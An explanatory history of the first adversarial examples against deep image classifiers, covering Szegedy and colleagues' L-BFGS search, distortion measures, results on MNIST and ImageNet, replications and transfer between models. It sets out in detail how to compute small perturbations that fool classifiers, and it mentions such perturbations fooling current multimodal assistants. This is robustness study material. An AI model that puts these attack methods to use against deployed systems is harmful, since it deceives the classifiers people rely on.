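# The first demonstrations of adversarial examples in deep image classifiers, 2013 to 2015

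## Image classifiers in 2013 and the expectation of smoothness

An adversarial example originally meant an image altered very slightly, by a calculated amount at each pixel, so that a trained classifier that had labeled it correctly now gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted on the preprint server arXiv on 21 December 2013 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the seven researchers found a change, hardly visible to a person, that made the network misclassify the image. By their account, a relatively large fraction of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained from scratch on entirely separate examples.

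The term "adversarial example" has broadened since. Ian Goodfellow coined it while helping to write the paper, and the early work concerns only small changes to an input. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition that covers any input someone designs to cause a mistake, however large the change.

### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers, which researchers often scale to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so one of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Changing the image moves the point. If x is the original image and r is the list of changes, called the perturbation, then the altered image is x + r.

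A classifier is a function that takes a point in this space and returns one of k labels. A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

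pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The training loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which in this example is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

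Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images. For each image, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, while keeping the image fixed.

The same calculation also runs the other way round. Hold the weights fixed, carry backpropagation one step further, down to the pixels, and the result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: one number per pixel, showing how the loss responds when that pixel gets slightly brighter. For a small perturbation,

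loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g · r

where g is the input gradient and g · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Anyone who has the network can therefore work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken in order to make its answer worse. Szegedy and colleagues built their search, an optimizer that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, on this gradient.

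### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and there are several. Three norms, or measures of the length of a vector, recur in this literature:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, |r₁| + … + |rₙ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²).
- The maximum norm is the largest single change, max |rᵢ|.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations with a small L2 norm, but the figure they reported is a root-mean-square average, the distortion:

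distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Here x′ is the altered image, n is the number of pixels, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The distortion is the L2 norm divided by √n, so for a 784-pixel image it is the L2 norm divided by 28. Two changes to such an image can share a distortion and have little else in common:

| Change | L1 | L2 | Maximum | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.06 | 47.0 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
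| Three pixels by 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The first change alters every pixel faintly, by about 15 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The second turns three pixels from almost black to almost white, or the reverse.

None of these numbers measures what a person would notice, and L2 can mislead badly. In 2018, Goodfellow argued against L2 by looking for the closest pair of handwritten digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83, which is a distortion of about 0.10. Yet when he covered a 4 in random noise, the result was still a 4 but lay 4.8 from the clean version. L2 therefore puts the noisy 4 further from its original than the 4 and the 9 in the closest pair are from each other. The maximum norm orders them sensibly, with 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest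 pair of different digits. Readers need the 0.10 figure to judge the 2013 results, which are given in L2 and distortion.

### Three datasets and their networks

The smallest test bed was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and no one contributed to both the training and test sets. By 2013 researchers had tried dozens of methods on MNIST, with error rates from 12 percent for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23 percent for a committee of 35 networks.

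The MNIST models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked fell far short of that record. Their main comparison used six models. Three were softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, which differed only in the strength of their weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the best of them mislabelled 7.4 percent of the test digits. Two were ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and their test errors were 1.64 and 1.54 percent. The sixth put a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, and had an error of 1.9 percent. None was a convolutional network, the type that produced the best results of the time by sliding the same small filters across the whole image. But models this small take little computation to train repeatedly, which made MNIST well suited to controlled comparisons.

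For a leading network, they turned to ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest used roughly 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with the network now known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, 60 million parameters, and a softmax over the 1,000 classes. It took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Sutskever and six co-authors also wrote the paper that first reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers.

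The third network had learned mostly without labels. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder with a billion parameters on them, using 1,000 machines for three days. Szegedy and colleagues call it QuocNet, after the paper's first author, Quoc Le. Although the network was never told which frames contained faces, one of its units could separate faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies. To see what the face unit detected, Le and colleagues used an optimizer to find the input that activated it most, and the result looked like a face. Searching over pixels with the weights held fixed was therefore already a familiar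 technique, but researchers used it to understand networks, not to fool them. For the adversarial test, Szegedy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on QuocNet's final features to decide whether an image shows a car.

### Why the networks had earned trust

Computer vision researchers had not expected much of this approach. In the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most of their colleagues believed a vision system needed careful design by hand, and assumed that a network shown only images and object names would never learn to classify natural photographs. That view ended with the 2012 ImageNet contest, which scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is missing from a system's five best guesses. Each photograph had a single label, so with only one guess a system could be unfairly marked wrong for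 answering "apple" when a picture showed both an apple and a strawberry. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3 percent, and the next team's was 26.2 percent. The official results show that the 15.3 percent entry used extra training images, but the version without them still had an error of only 16.4 percent.

By 2013, the vast majority of teams in the ImageNet contest had adopted deep convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), count 24 teams that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The winning error rate without outside data fell to 11.7 percent.

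On easier tasks, researchers were already comparing classifiers with people. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported an error of 0.23 percent on MNIST and put human error at about 0.2 percent. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, the system had an error of 0.54 percent, and people made twice as many mistakes. Its confidence also seemed informative. The probabilities were mostly close to zero or one, but they tended to be low for the signs it got wrong. Cireşan and colleagues calculated that rejecting the 6.67 percent of images with the lowest confidence would leave a single mistake on the rest of the test set.

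Goodfellow dates "human-level" performance on several benchmarks to about 2013, though he grants that they are poorly suited to comparing classifiers with people. That date is early for ImageNet, where human top-5 error was estimated at about 5.1 percent, based on one well-trained annotator and 1,500 images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported the first published result below that figure, 4.94 percent. But Goodfellow seems right about why the timing mattered. Hardly anyone was interested in one more way to make classifiers fail while they were failing all the time, and strange mistakes became worth explaining only when mistakes were rare.

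### The smoothness assumption

Some of the enthusiasm for deep networks came from the argument that they could generalize to inputs far from their training data. Two photographs of the same chair from different sides can be far apart in pixel values, and a network with many layers was supposed to label both correctly even if it had seen no training image near the second one. Szegedy and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the network already classifies inputs very close to the training images correctly. That is, for some small enough radius ε > 0 around a training input x, the model will give a high probability of the correct class to any x + r with ‖r‖ < ε.

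The smoothness assumption holds that a trained model's classification of an image stays the same when the image changes too little for a person to see. It is easily confused with the undisputed fact that such a change does not turn a picture of a bus into a picture of an ostrich. The assumption is reasonable for many older methods because of how they are built. A kernel method, for instance, typically compares a new input with stored training examples and counts the nearby ones more heavily, so a tiny change to the input changes the comparisons only a little. In a deep network, how fast the output can change depends on the weights, which training adjusts to fit the labels.

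Still, there were decent reasons to expect smoothness. Distance in pixel space carries information about class. On MNIST, copying the label of the nearest training image under L2 gives an error of only 5 percent. Networks also did well on test images they had never seen, which would be unlikely if they behaved erratically around their training images. AlexNet's developers had trained it for a kind of stability by showing it randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions of each photograph, and they found that it overfitted substantially without the crops and reflections. QuocNet's face unit kept responding when Le and colleagues shifted, resized or turned a face, although they checked this on only ten faces for each kind of change. An invisible change in brightness seems easier to handle than a head turning away from the camera.

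The trouble is that all of this evidence concerns averages, or changes that someone chose without consulting the network. Test error is the fraction of test images a classifier gets wrong. If the test images come at random from the same source as the training images, that fraction estimates the chance of a mistake on the next random image. Smoothness concerns a different quantity, the fraction of images that have at least one misclassified point within distance ε:

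average error: the share of images x with f(x) ≠ y

worst-case error: the share of images x for which some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + r) ≠ y

Here f is the classifier and y the correct label. The first number can be tiny while the second is 100 percent. As an invented example, suppose that mislabelled points fill one billionth of the volume of the small ball around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Moving every image to a random point in its ball would then produce 0.00001 mistakes on average, so an experimenter could repeat the test thousands of times and expect to see none. Yet all 10,000 images would have a misclassified neighbour. Random crops and recolouring during training have the same limitation, because they also sample changes without regard to where the model is weak. An attacker can instead use the input gradient to search directly for a misclassified point and, as Goodfellow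 notes, can submit it repeatedly once it is found.

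## Finding the smallest misclassifying change with L-BFGS

To search for a misclassified neighbour, Szegedy and colleagues hold a trained network f fixed, take an image x and a label l that the network does not currently give it, and look for the perturbation r that solves:

minimize ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of values in the image. The solution x + r is the closest image to x that the network labels l, or one of the closest if several tie.

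The experimenter chooses the target label, l. For the AlexNet pictures in the 2013 paper, the target was always "ostrich". Producing a chosen label is harder than producing any wrong label. Finding the closest image with any wrong label would require solving the problem for every wrong label and keeping the shortest r, which means 9 runs per image on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle reimplemented the method in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), judged that this would take too much computation on ImageNet, and chose their targets at random.

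The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white) so that the result can be displayed as an image. Most image files can store only 256 levels, and the constraint does not require pixel values to match them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that earlier work mostly ignored this, and that rounding to the nearest level can slightly weaken an adversarial example when the changes are very small.

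The condition f(x + r) = l is the difficult part because a label stays constant under most tiny changes and then jumps, leaving no gradient to follow. For a linear classifier, the region labelled l is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a point that small moves cannot improve is the best point overall. A network's region can bend or split into separate pieces, and finding the nearest point in one piece does not rule out a closer point in another.

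### Trading size against loss

The way around the jump is to replace the label with the loss for l, which falls smoothly as l becomes more probable. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solve

minimize c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where c > 0 sets the price of each unit of change. This is a penalty method: a cost in the objective takes the place of a strict condition. Since nothing now forces the label to become l, the search needs an outer loop:

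1. Choose a value of c.
2. Run box-constrained L-BFGS until the objective stops falling.
3. Give x + r to the network and read off the label.
4. Change c and repeat, keeping the smallest r that produced l.

A classifier with two pixels and two classes is small enough to work by hand. Suppose its score for class B minus its score for class A is s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6.1, so that it answers B when s is positive. The image (0.8, 0.8) has s = −0.5 and gets the label A. The target is B. The shortest route to the boundary runs along the weights (3, 4), and for a linear classifier there is a formula for it, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as a building block:

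r = −s · w / ‖w‖² = 0.5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.06, 0.08)

The length of r is 0.1, and the new image (0.86, 0.88) lies exactly on the boundary, so moving it any further in the same direction makes the classifier label it B.

The image (0.6, 0.95) also has s = −0.5, but the same r would push its second pixel to 1.03, outside the box. That pixel can rise by only 0.05, which adds 0.2 to the score, so the first pixel must rise by 0.1 to add the other 0.3. The smallest change within the box is therefore r = (0.1, 0.05), with a length of 0.112, about 12 percent longer than the smallest change without the box.

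The penalty method should find the same answers. With the usual softmax loss, the best r for the first image depends on c as follows:

| c | Best r | Length of r | Probability of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.28 | 0.71 | B |
| 2 | (0.11, 0.14) | 0.18 | 0.60 | B |
| 2.5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.50 | tie |
| 3 | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.40 | A |
| 3.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.38 | A |

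If c, the weight on the size of the change, is too small, the optimizer keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in B until both pixels are white, and if c is too large, it stops before reaching the decision boundary. The smallest misclassifying change comes from the largest c that still succeeds, which is just under 2.5 here.

### Which c to look for

Szegedy and colleagues instead describe a line search for the minimum c > 0 at which the solution gets the label l. The two-pixel example has no such minimum, because every positive c below 2.5 gives the label l, and the smallest values give the largest change.

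Nor is this a quirk of the example. Let r₁ be the best perturbation for c₁ and r₂ the best for a larger c₂. Each beats the other at its own price:

c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂

c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0, so r₂ cannot be longer than r₁. This holds for any network, provided the optimizer finds the best r at each c.

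The most likely explanation is an error in the write-up. "Minimum" would be correct if the constant c multiplied the loss instead of the size of the change. Minimizing c as printed would have produced strong, visible changes, but the changes in the paper's pictures are faint.

Later authors have dealt with the sentence in different ways, mostly without comment. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by the constant c and look for the lowest value that works. They double c until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest known failure and the lowest known success. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, keep c as the multiplier on the perturbation's size and search for the maximum c. Carlini and Wagner also keep it there when they describe the 2013 attack, but look for the c that gives the closest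 adversarial example, which is correct whether c multiplies the size or the loss.

Some surveys are less careful. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) repeats the search for the minimum c. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the size of the change by c, then raises c until the attack succeeds. This is the wrong direction, because a higher c penalizes the change more, so an attack that fails at a low c will also fail at a higher one. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) replaces the L2 norm with the maximum norm and calls the penalty problem convex, though it generally isn't for a neural network. Anyone reimplementing the attack from a secondary source should check the formula first.

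### What L-BFGS does

For each c, the optimizer has to find the lowest point of a function of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The gradient gives the downhill direction but not how far to go. Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, helps determine the distance. In one dimension, suppose the slope is −4 at position 0 and −2 at position 1. The slope has risen by 2 in one unit, so the optimizer jumps to position 2, where the slope will reach zero if it keeps rising at that rate.

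The full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of pixel values, or about 23 billion entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) never builds this table. After each step it records the change in position and the change in gradient, and it keeps only the last few such pairs (15 in Tabacof and Valle's version). It uses these pairs to estimate the curvature, then moves towards the lowest point of the resulting quadratic approximation, adjusting the step length so that the actual objective falls.

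Earlier attacks used a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, which Carlini and Wagner identify as L-BFGS-B. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal describe this algorithm in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. In each round, it first follows the downhill path, stopping any variable that reaches a bound, until its quadratic approximation of the objective stops falling. It then holds the stopped variables fixed and optimizes the rest, shortening the move if it would leave the box. In the second two-pixel case, it fixes the second pixel at white and then adjusts only the first. The method needs only gradients, which backpropagation supplies, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables.

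L-BFGS was close to a default choice in 2013. In *On Optimization Methods for Deep Learning*, Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2011) had argued that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, takes too much manual tuning, and that off-the-shelf L-BFGS was often faster and more stable. Their convolutional network trained with L-BFGS reached an error of 0.69 percent on MNIST, then the best result without distorted training images or unsupervised pretraining. Le also led the work on QuocNet, and Szegedy and colleagues trained their own MNIST models with L-BFGS.

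L-BFGS suits attacks even better than training. Its main weakness in training is that each step needs a gradient over the whole dataset, whereas an attack involves a single image. Attacks also have relatively few variables to optimize. Tabacof and Valle count 784 for MNIST and 146,523 for the ImageNet network they attacked, compared with hundreds of millions of weights in the largest networks of the time.

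### What an approximate minimum can show

Szegedy and colleagues say that the penalty method finds the exact closest image when the loss is convex, but only an approximation for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. The method is exact for a convex loss with two classes, as the example illustrates. With more than two, it may not be exact even for a linear softmax classifier, because the softmax loss depends on the probability of every rival class, while the label depends only on the strongest rival. The optimizer may therefore change the image partly to suppress classes that would not have prevented the misclassification, and end up slightly further from x than necessary.

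When the classifier is a network, the search can also stop at a local minimum, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest misclassifying change. An adversarial example at distance 1.7 shows that the network makes a mistake at that distance, but there may be another at 0.5. Overestimating the distance doesn't weaken the claim that misclassified images lie very close to correctly classified ones, since a better search could only strengthen it. It matters more when someone ranks networks by the distance the search finds. A network may look robust because its loss is hard to optimize. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner's search succeeded on every image.

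On ordinary networks, the 2013 search seems to have found changes reasonably close to the smallest possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with their own method on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its changes were on average 4 to 30 percent longer than theirs. Carlini and Wagner, using a different optimizer on MNIST, found that cross-entropy, the usual softmax loss, gave changes about a quarter longer than the most effective loss they tried.

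### Mining for hard examples

Szegedy and colleagues compare the search to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which a researcher trains a model, finds the training examples to which the model wrongly gives a low probability, increases their share of the training set, and trains again. The adversarial search also looks for images the current model gets wrong, but it creates new images instead of selecting existing ones. Each new image can keep the original's label, because a change too small to see should not change the correct answer.

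Szegedy and colleagues call the usual random crops and distortions statistically inefficient because the variants of any one image are highly correlated. They propose an adaptive version that exploits the model's current weaknesses.

Random sampling works poorly because images have so many dimensions. In a linear classifier, only the part of r that points along the weights affects the score. A random vector in m dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√m of its length along any given line, so random noise has to be roughly √m times as long as the best perturbation to change the score by the same amount. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, in which the factor grows as √m but also depends on how often the noise must change the label. They also measured the gap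 on a linear classifier that tells 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. Adversarial changes had an average length of 0.08, while random noise needed a length of 0.97 to change the label even 1 percent of the time.

### The cost of the search

Searching with L-BFGS is far more efficient than guessing, but it is still slow. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, each value of c takes many steps, and each image takes several values of c. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 iterations per value and started each run from the previous solution to save time. On a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the 2013 method at more than 2 seconds per image for a fully connected MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They did not report an ImageNet time for this method.

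A few seconds per image is fast enough for a page of illustrations but slow for training. At 2 seconds each, making one adversarial example for every MNIST training image takes 33 hours, and training requires new examples as the weights change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) says that this computing time made extensive experiments difficult, and it introduces an alternative that needs only one gradient calculation per image.

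## How small the changes were

On AlexNet, the search succeeded with changes of less than 1 percent of the brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues ran it on 64 photographs and reported an average distortion of 0.006508, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Their illustrations show photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, altered versions that it labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus", and the difference between the two, magnified ten times. The researchers chose the displayed images at random and discarded none.

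The search succeeded in all 64 attempts, which is decent evidence that a small change can make the network misclassify nearly any photograph. If the search failed on one photograph in twenty, a random sample of 64 would include at least one failure about 96 percent of the time. The evidence about the size of the changes is weaker, because a single average doesn't show how much the distortion varied between images, or whether some labels were harder to reach than "ostrich".

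After faint changes, QuocNet's car classifier no longer recognised randomly chosen photographs that it had previously classified as cars. This result is shown only in example images, with no distortion figure, so QuocNet's fragility can't be compared with AlexNet's. QuocNet had learned its features without labels, and only the small classifier on top learned from labelled images. Training a whole network to predict labels therefore can't be the only source of the problem.

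### Six models on handwritten digits

The MNIST experiments are better documented. For each of the six models, Szegedy and colleagues give the average distortion at which accuracy fell to zero:

| Model | Training error | Test error | Distortion | Steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 |
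| Softmax, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder with softmax on top | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

Stronger weight decay made the softmax classifiers harder to fool but less accurate. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the distortion needed to fool them by about 60 percent and lowered test accuracy by 2 percentage points. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased the distortion by another 40 percent and lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

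Weight decay must have done this by changing the direction of the weights. Smaller weights do react less to a change in the input, but halving every weight and the constant term in a linear classifier leaves the boundary where it was. With two classes, a very heavy penalty pushes the weights towards the difference between the classes' average images, the direction along which those averages lie furthest apart. An attacker then has to change an image more to get it misclassified, but the classifier loses the finer contrasts that separate an awkwardly written 4 from a 9.

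The two networks with hidden layers made about a fifth as many test errors as the best softmax classifier, but changes of almost the same size caused them to misclassify images. The linear models failed too, so it is hard to attribute the failures to depth alone. The autoencoder model withstood larger changes than either network and was only slightly less accurate, but one model of its kind isn't enough to show why.

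Goodfellow's closest pair of digits with different labels, the 4 and the 9, are 0.10 apart in the same unit. The average change that fooled the most heavily penalized softmax classifier was 0.14, more than enough to turn that 4 into that 9, so its failures are the least surprising in the table. The two networks failed with changes about 60 percent as large as the distance between the two digits.

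### Random noise of the same size

Szegedy and colleagues also tried random noise, because a small change that flips a label would mean little if any change of that size did the same. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made digits hardly readable, yet 51 percent of them still got the right label, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Optimized changes with a distortion of about 0.06 left none correct on the model they were made for.

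The comparison is imprecise because the caption doesn't name the classifier that scored 51 percent, and clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range would reduce the distortion on a black background to about 0.5. That would still be eight times the size of the optimized change.

The same paper also tested noise closer in size to the optimized changes, which makes for a fairer comparison. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two networks with hidden layers made no errors, and the autoencoder model got 0.8 percent wrong. The softmax classifiers had error rates between 5 and 18.3 percent, about the same as on clean training digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly five times the optimized distortion, raised the error rates of the two networks with hidden layers only to 5 and 4.3 percent.

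Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, draws the natural conclusion that the structure of the change matters as well as its size. The slides give the noise level for the 51 percent result as 0.1, but this must be a mistake, since every model in the paper classified more than 80 percent of digits correctly at that level.

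### What a viewer would notice

The changes to the AlexNet images can fairly be called imperceptible. The word fits MNIST less well, because an average change of 16 steps shows up as grey smudges on and around the strokes, though the digits stay easy to read. Averages also understate the most visible changes. Tabacof and Valle found in 2015 that the changes had much heavier tails than Gaussian noise, meaning that a few pixels changed far more than the rest.

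Distortion depends on image size as well as on how far the image moves, so the tenfold gap between the two datasets does not make AlexNet ten times as fragile. A colour photograph at AlexNet's input size has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so a change of the same L2 length gives about a fourteenth of the distortion. If the AlexNet average counts all three colour values per pixel, it corresponds to an L2 length of about 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the best softmax classifier on MNIST. Tabacof and Valle, who repeated the attack on both datasets, judged the MNIST classifiers more robust because their distortions were larger and easier to see. That is reasonable if robustness is measured by visibility, but the ranking could reverse if it is measured by L2 distance.

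Szegedy and colleagues tested no human viewers, so the claim that people can hardly see the changes rests on their own judgement and the printed pictures. Shalizi suggested recruiting people online to find out what the altered images look like to them. Such a test can be simple. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked six people to sort photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns into ten categories, and their average accuracy stayed above 93 percent at every level of opacity. The patterns were plainly visible, so the test measured whether people still recognised the object, not whether they noticed the change. Recognition is enough to show that a classifier is wrong, and people would surely recognise the objects in the 2013 images. The stronger claim that the changes are invisible needed a separate test.

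### Early repetitions

Other researchers soon got similar numbers. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added a convolutional network for MNIST. Its test error was 0.9 percent on clean digits and 100 percent on altered ones. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three models, including OverFeat, a convolutional network from the 2013 ImageNet contest. Much later, Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, ran the L-BFGS attack on 900 MNIST cases and on 112 ImageNet cases for VGG16, a network from the 2014 contest.

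| Data | Network | Measured by | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Szegedy and colleagues | 0.0065 |
| ImageNet | OverFeat | Tabacof and Valle | 0.0075 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Bell | 0.0107 |
| MNIST | Linear (weakest weight decay in 2013) | Szegedy and colleagues | 0.062 |
| MNIST | Linear | Tabacof and Valle | 0.072 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 200 | Szegedy and colleagues | 0.065 |
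| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 200 | Gu and Rigazio | 0.087 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 200 | Bell | 0.089 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | Tabacof and Valle | 0.090 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | Gu and Rigazio | 0.095 |

Tabacof and Valle give the standard deviation of the changes on a 0-to-255 scale, which equals the distortion only if brightening and darkening cancel out. They also list a mean of 118 for OverFeat, presumably an artefact of rescaling, since a shift that large would be obvious. Gu and Rigazio print the distortion formula without its square root, but they almost certainly took the root, because otherwise their 0.087 would mean an average change of 75 steps. They also used one value of the constant c for a whole dataset, chosen so that about 99 percent of the altered digits were misclassified. Many digits were therefore changed more than necessary, which may explain part of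 the difference from the 2013 figures.

The AlexNet average comes without a measure of spread, but the OverFeat result includes one. The changes to the 125 images averaged 1.9 steps with a standard deviation of 2.0, so some photographs must have needed changes several times the average.

Researchers also tested how easily adversarial images lose their effect when altered further. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to each image, 100 times at each of several strengths. Removing the wrong label completely took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial change, especially on ImageNet, although the correctly classified originals were even more stable. Gu and Rigazio tried blurring the images instead. On their convolutional network, the strongest blur cut the error on adversarial digits from 100 to 43.8 percent, but raised the error on clean digits from 0.9 to 4 percent.

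An autoencoder trained to turn adversarial digits back into clean ones removed at least 90 percent of the errors, even for digits made to fool a different model. But when the search was repeated on the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, it needed smaller changes than it had for the classifier alone. For the convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

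Ordinary training still produces classifiers that fail under tiny changes. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for four standard network designs, trained without any defence on 100 ImageNet categories and attacked with changes of size at most 0.25. That limit must be an L2 length, because no undefended network would keep much accuracy if an attacker could change every pixel by a quarter of the full range. At the usual input size, it amounts to a distortion of 0.00064, or about 0.16 of a brightness step. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79 to 45.9 percent, and VGG-16's from 82.5 to 41.4 percent. DenseNet-161, the most resistant of the four, still misclassified almost a third of the images it had classified correctly before the attack.

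These changes are about a tenth the size of the AlexNet average, but the tests differ: Szegedy and colleagues wanted a particular wrong label for every image, while here any wrong label would presumably do, and many images were still classified correctly. Saving the images in an ordinary file would also mostly erase the changes. They average 0.16 of a step, so at least 89 percent of the values must change by less than half a step, and rounding would restore those values.

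Stronger attacks might do even more damage. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony, Pintor and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and none matched the best known result on every image and model. One attack scored 90.9 percent of the ideal in its original code but about 26 percent in another library.

Small changes in many different directions can cause the same image to be misclassified. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest misclassified point to each, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on. For an undefended network, the changes became noticeable only after about 50 directions.

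Many current experiments allow larger changes than the 2013 search needed, commonly up to 8 steps for any single pixel value. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares changes of that size with everyday image processing, using a computed score of perceptual difference. The adversarial changes averaged 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it, and far above the 0.006 for resaving it as a high-quality JPEG. The paper reports that the changes were perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images, and it does not claim that they are invisible.

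Larger models are better at resisting visible, unoptimized changes. Across 36 recent image models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size cut the success rate of such changes by about 13 percentage points. Optimized changes can still fool large commercial systems, including ones whose gradients the attacker can't see. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

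## Errors shared across models and training sets

Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered slightly to fool one network often fooled other networks too. This surprised them more than the errors themselves, especially when the other network had been trained on different images. Training starts from random weights and uses only a sample of images, so each network could have had its own blind spots, which an optimizer that follows the gradients would be good at finding. In that case, other networks should have classified the altered image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues later called these shared errors "the most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples.

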